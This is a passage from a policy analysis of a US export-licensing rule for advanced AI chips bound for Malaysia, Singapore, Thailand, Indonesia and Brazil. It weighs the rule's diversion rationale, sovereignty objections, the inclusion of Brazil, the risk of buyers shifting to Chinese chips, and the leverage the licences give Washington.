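The advantage has limits. American companies also need a licence to supply Chinese customers above the threshold, so they cannot take over that business without one. The Thai source expects ordinary server hosting and corporate cloud services that don't use advanced AI chips to continue normally. A Thai bank that wants to keep its data with a Thai provider may accept slower access to new chips.

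How much local operators lose depends mostly on how quickly BIS processes licences. A one-month wait would be a nuisance in a project that takes two years to build, but after nine months the customers might well have signed with someone else. By early December there was no public record of approvals, refusals or processing times under the new requirement.

### Sovereignty, the choice of countries and missing evidence

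The sovereignty argument is that a Malaysian company should not need Washington's permission to buy a server from Taiwan, let alone to sell it to a neighbour. Defenders of the rules can reply that the United States has regulated such chips abroad for years and that nobody has to buy them. This reply is fairly convincing for new purchases, where the buyer knows the conditions, but weaker for an operator that bought its chips freely in 2025 and now needs a licence to keep a customer.

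In their reported statements, none of the five governments rejected US jurisdiction. Malaysia and Singapore say they do not enforce foreign export controls, but Malaysia told its companies to obey this one. That instruction is better evidence that Malaysia depends on Nvidia's best chips, which have no close substitute, than that it agrees with the rule.

The choice of countries is easier to criticise, especially the inclusion of Brazil. *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA* (Lucas, 2026) points out that no other Latin American country is on the list. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) says that the rule gives no reason for grouping Brazil with four Southeast Asian hubs, and suggests that the most likely reason is a data centre project for TikTok under construction at the port of Pecém.

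That motive is plausible, but it does not fit well with the reason BIS gave, which was a higher risk of diversion. If TikTok openly uses chips at Pecém, nobody has diverted them. The headquarters test already covered chips that a Chinese company buys, and the worldwide data centre rule covers most of the chips it rents. Listing Brazil adds a check on sellers who do not know, or claim not to know, who the customer is. BIS may think that check is worthwhile, but the listing also means that a university in São Paulo now needs a licence.

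Singapore's complaint about evidence is better founded than Malaysia's. Its home affairs ministry said the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially in the case involving Super Micro (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). Singapore's fraud cases depend on suppliers' records held in the United States. But Teo played down the dispute and urged people to consider the whole relationship.

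Johari's request that Washington provide names is reasonable where the buyer used a shell company or the servers passed through Malaysia under false papers. But Malaysian customs should already know who imported servers openly, and the government chose not to require permits for AI chip imports. Malaysia could have collected some of the evidence it is requesting from Washington.

### Would the rule push buyers towards Chinese chips?

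Microsoft argued in early 2025 that the Diffusion Rule would push customers toward Chinese suppliers, and similar warnings have returned. The Thai industry source says that Chinese cloud providers in Thailand may struggle to expand with US chips and may turn to Chinese ones. This forecast concerns Chinese companies, which have more reason to switch than a Malaysian bank or a Brazilian university.

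Limited supply is still an obstacle to exporting Chinese chips, as it was in 2025. As long as Chinese manufacturers cannot meet demand at home, every chip installed in Bangkok is one that a company in Shenzhen cannot use. That would not be a bad outcome for Washington if the aim is to limit China's own computing power. BIS also warned in May 2025 that using certain advanced Chinese chips, such as Huawei's Ascend processors, could breach US export controls, which would make many international companies hesitate to use them.

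The more serious, longer-term risk is that once a data centre's engineers and customers have adapted their software to Chinese chips, they will have less reason to return to American ones when licences become easier to get. Nvidia would lose sales, and BIS would no longer know who was using the computing power, because its licence records cover only American technology. A halt of a few weeks is unlikely to cause this change, but a year of uncertainty could, particularly in Thailand, where much of the planned capacity has yet to be built and operators can still choose their equipment.

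### Licences and leverage

Supporters of the rule first cite the risk of diversion. Public evidence of this risk is strong for Malaysia, substantial for Singapore and Thailand, and thin for Indonesia and Brazil. Supporters also argue that a licence gives honest companies a predictable way to buy chips. Johari's remark about clear direction and Hafid's point that exports remain possible fit this argument. On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said that only trusted partners would keep access to American technology, and that he looked forward to working with Singapore, Indonesia and others on secure exports.

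So far the licensing route is less predictable in practice than on paper. Indonesian and Thai officials expect BIS to judge applications case by case, which rules out automatic refusal but leaves unclear what a company has to show. The number of applications could also be a problem, since the 117 projects in Malaysia and 42 in Thailand might produce 100 or more for their first orders alone, depending on how many are American-owned. While Nvidia is holding back shipments, even a buyer with a licence may not get its servers.

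The argument about leverage has more support. Governments that could lose access to chips have a reason to find out where those chips go. Within two weeks of the announcement, Malaysia had promised a review of past shipments, Indonesia had urged operators to check their customers' workloads, and Singapore had repeated its offer of inspections. On 1 December Johari asked Washington for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips, an admission that Malaysia's records were inadequate.

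It is harder to tell how much of this the rule caused. The Megaspeed scandal broke on 8 November and would have embarrassed all the governments concerned even without the rule. Malaysia had introduced its permit in July 2025 and made both airport seizures before the rule existed. Most of the newer steps are also promises, which are easy to make. An import register in Malaysia, or a Thai permit for AI chips in transit, would be stronger evidence of a change in policy.

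Leverage also works better when a government knows what it would gain by cooperating. BIS has described how it might punish countries that tolerate evasion, but it does not seem to have said what would get a country off the list. If Singapore's talks lead to faster licences in return for inspections, Malaysia and Thailand would have a concrete reason to offer the same. Without a reward like this, a Malaysian minister could reasonably question the value of inspecting shipments for another year.
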